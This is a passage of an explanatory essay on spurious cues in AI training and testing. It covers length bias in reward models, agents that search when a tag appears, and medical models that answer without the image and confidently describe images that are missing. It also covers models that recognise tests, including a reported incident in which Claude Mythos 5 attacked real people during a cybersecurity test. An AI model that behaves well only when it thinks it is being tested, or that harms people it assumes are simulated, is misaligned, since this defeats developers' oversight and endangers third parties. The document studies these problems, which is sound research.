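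Of the people who hold the other two views, some would leave out unstable cues and so remove length from the score, and others would re-estimate the base rate by asking people about the new, longer answers. Most published corrections are attempts to remove length.

### Correcting for length

*CoLD* (2025) lists several methods for correcting the effect of length on reward scores. The simplest subtracts a penalty proportional to length. Another trains a separate component to learn the effect of length, so that the rest of the reward model can learn what people want. Others estimate the effect from the average reward of similar cases and subtract the estimate.

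Some corrections work well by their own measures. The rescaled reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* kept the average answer at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on the chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of that improvement can't have required longer answers.

Other corrections have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a wordy correct answer (477). A reward model unaffected by length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was wordy, but several newer models did so less often, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The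 newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, which Fein and colleagues think can create the opposite bias.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer maths answers. Length is therefore an unstable cue, since whether it raises or lowers the score depends on the subject and the reward model.

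Fein and colleagues' own correction works inside the network. They compare its internal activity on wordy and concise correct answers to find a direction *p* that represents wordiness, then remove that part of the activity *h*:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This narrowed the gap in both kinds of reward model without making them less accurate on concise answers.

Even a correction that removes length may move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with and without a length penalty, four times at each setting:

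| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident answers. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer included an expression of doubt. Khani and Liang saw a similar substitution: after they removed hair colour from a model, it became more sensitive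 to earrings.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of old answers can always distinguish a real correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To prove this, they construct four starting models for which the old answers give identical evidence. Training these models with the corrected reward produces results ranging from a clean improvement to a model that is worse than before. Testers can tell these results apart if they also examine answers from the trained models and track other features, such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with this evidence.

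This supports those who would measure a cue again in the new population. But each round of training creates another population, so developers would have to keep measuring, and they would still miss substitutions in features they didn't track.

### A tag that triggers a search

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train *agents*, language models that can take actions such as searching the web. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running Python code. The agents earned reward only for a correct final answer.

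In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cue might be a label resembling an entry in a web index, or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. They then gave the agent the same maths problems with and without the cue. The web-index label raised the share of school maths problems on which the agent searched from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so someone checking only the answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches.

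The strength of the pattern mattered. Yang and colleagues varied how many of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were ones that called for a search, and measured how far the instruction raised the search rate on maths problems:

| Share of cued training questions that called for a search | Rise on harder maths (percentage points) | Rise on school maths (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
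| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and nearly absent at 70% and below. But this result comes from one cue and one training run at each level, so the threshold could differ for another cue.

A strong pattern wasn't enough by itself. When Yang and colleagues instead attached code-like cues to the maths problems, the agents ran hardly any extra code on factual questions. These agents had improved a lot at factual questions during training but little at maths, and the researchers suggest that agents link a cue to a tool only once they can use that tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, as code-like cues attached to factual questions raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points.

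To fix the problem, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. The cues then raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points. With the answer-tag instruction present, accuracy on school maths rose from 81.6% to 91.8%. But these results are for maths problems, where an agent that never searched would do just as well, so they don't show whether the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

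This reliance is not justified on any view. For someone who uses all the evidence, the cue adds nothing, because they can tell from the question itself whether a search would help. Those who would leave out unstable cues object because the cue no longer predicts the need for a search when it appears on a maths problem. Anyone who re-estimated the link there would give the cue no weight. By Thomson's standard, the need for a search explained the cue in training, because the researchers had added it to factual questions, but nothing connects the two in the test.

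On the task-based view, the fault is partly in the specification, since the reward never penalised a needless search, and partly goal misgeneralisation. When every cued question was factual, "search if the question is factual" and "search if the cue is present" fitted the training questions equally well. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" similarly both fitted the training levels.

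### Medical questions without the image

Researchers often test whether a model can interpret medical images by asking it questions about them, but models can answer many of these questions without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy.

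That figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them keeps two-thirds of its accuracy. But on 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them, well above the 20% expected from random guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. It learned patterns in the questions and answers that let it outperform all the leading models on new questions and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models beat chance on medical exams even when given only the answer options.

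Some of these patterns are simple base rates. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 55.3% of 2,548 chest X-ray questions correctly, outscoring two models built to take images. Answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a medical model without the image almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it was right about nearly all normal cases and wrong about nearly all abnormal ones. The pneumonia model that never flags a fixed-scanner patient at a 50% cut-off behaves similarly.

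Whether this is a failure depends on what the question is for. If a doctor has lost an X-ray and wants the most likely diagnosis, a guess from the symptoms and disease rates is sound. But the benchmarks are supposed to measure how well a model reads images, so the same guess is a failure there, however often it is right.

People who would use every cue accept the guess, but they would also expect the model to take the missing image into account, because its absence is evidence too. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, leading models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked one model to diagnose nonexistent images, its answers included heart attacks and melanomas, and it reported diseases more often overall than normal findings. If an image failed to upload, a hospital could receive such an answer without any warning.

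The patterns in exam questions may not hold among a hospital's patients, so people who would exclude unstable cues oppose relying on those patterns. People who would re-estimate base rates object only if the model uses the exam's rates in the hospital. Others reject group rates as evidence about one patient. For them, "no pathology seen" fails the sensitivity test because the model would have given that answer even if the patient were ill. A guess based on that patient's own symptoms might pass.

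Testers can try to remove the questions that don't need an image. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. This also discards questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would together eliminate 49% of the questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below chance, on the remaining microscope questions, so the filtered score is not a fair measure of its ability to read images either.

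Another approach is to examine the model's reasoning as well as its answer. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blanks reduced accuracy by about 25% but reduced reasoning-quality scores by 30–51%.

### Recognising a test

Developers test language models before release to learn how they will behave in ordinary use. If a model can recognise a test, "this looks like a test" becomes a context cue, and that cue can be accurate.

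Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how well the models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own.

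Li and colleagues' benchmark itself contained a context cue, which was the model that wrote each conversation. In one experiment, every model judged the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The writer explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have explained none, so Li and colleagues adjust the scores for the writer.

An accurate cue can make test results misleading. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. Suppose also that it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real situations for tests, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Testers will see bad behaviour 1.9% of the time and users will see it 8.2% of the time, and the gap would widen if the model distinguished tests from real situations more accurately.

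Evidence that real models behave this differently is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six open models it studied differed between tests and ordinary use, but this need not affect what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews a study that strengthened or weakened models' awareness of a test and found that their safety-related behaviour changed, though in different directions for different models. Another study it reviews added statements about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removed them, and found small effects at most.

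Uncertainty about how test awareness affects a model's behaviour is already a practical problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

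People who would use every cue do not object to the model recognising a test, since its belief that it is being tested is often correct. But Good's theorem applies only to the decision-maker who has the information. Here the developers decide whether to release the model, and the model's use of the cue makes their evidence worse. On the task-based view, recognising a maths exam is harmless if the model tries equally hard elsewhere, but a safety test fails if the model behaves well only because it is being tested.

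People who would exclude unstable cues want the model to behave the same whether or not such a cue is present, which is a form of the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues defined. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it is being tested, though the model may point out that it might be in a test.

Those who favour re-estimating would let the model recognise tests, then measure how much its behaviour changes and correct the results, much as cheema recommends. This requires developers to observe the model in ordinary use, which may be getting harder. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence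 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

The cue can also mislead the model. Most people who appear in a test scenario may be simulated, but that doesn't establish whether a particular person is, so those who distrust group rates would condemn relying on the cue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 was in a cybersecurity test but tried to attack real people who had no part in it. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications.

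A mistaken belief may not fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
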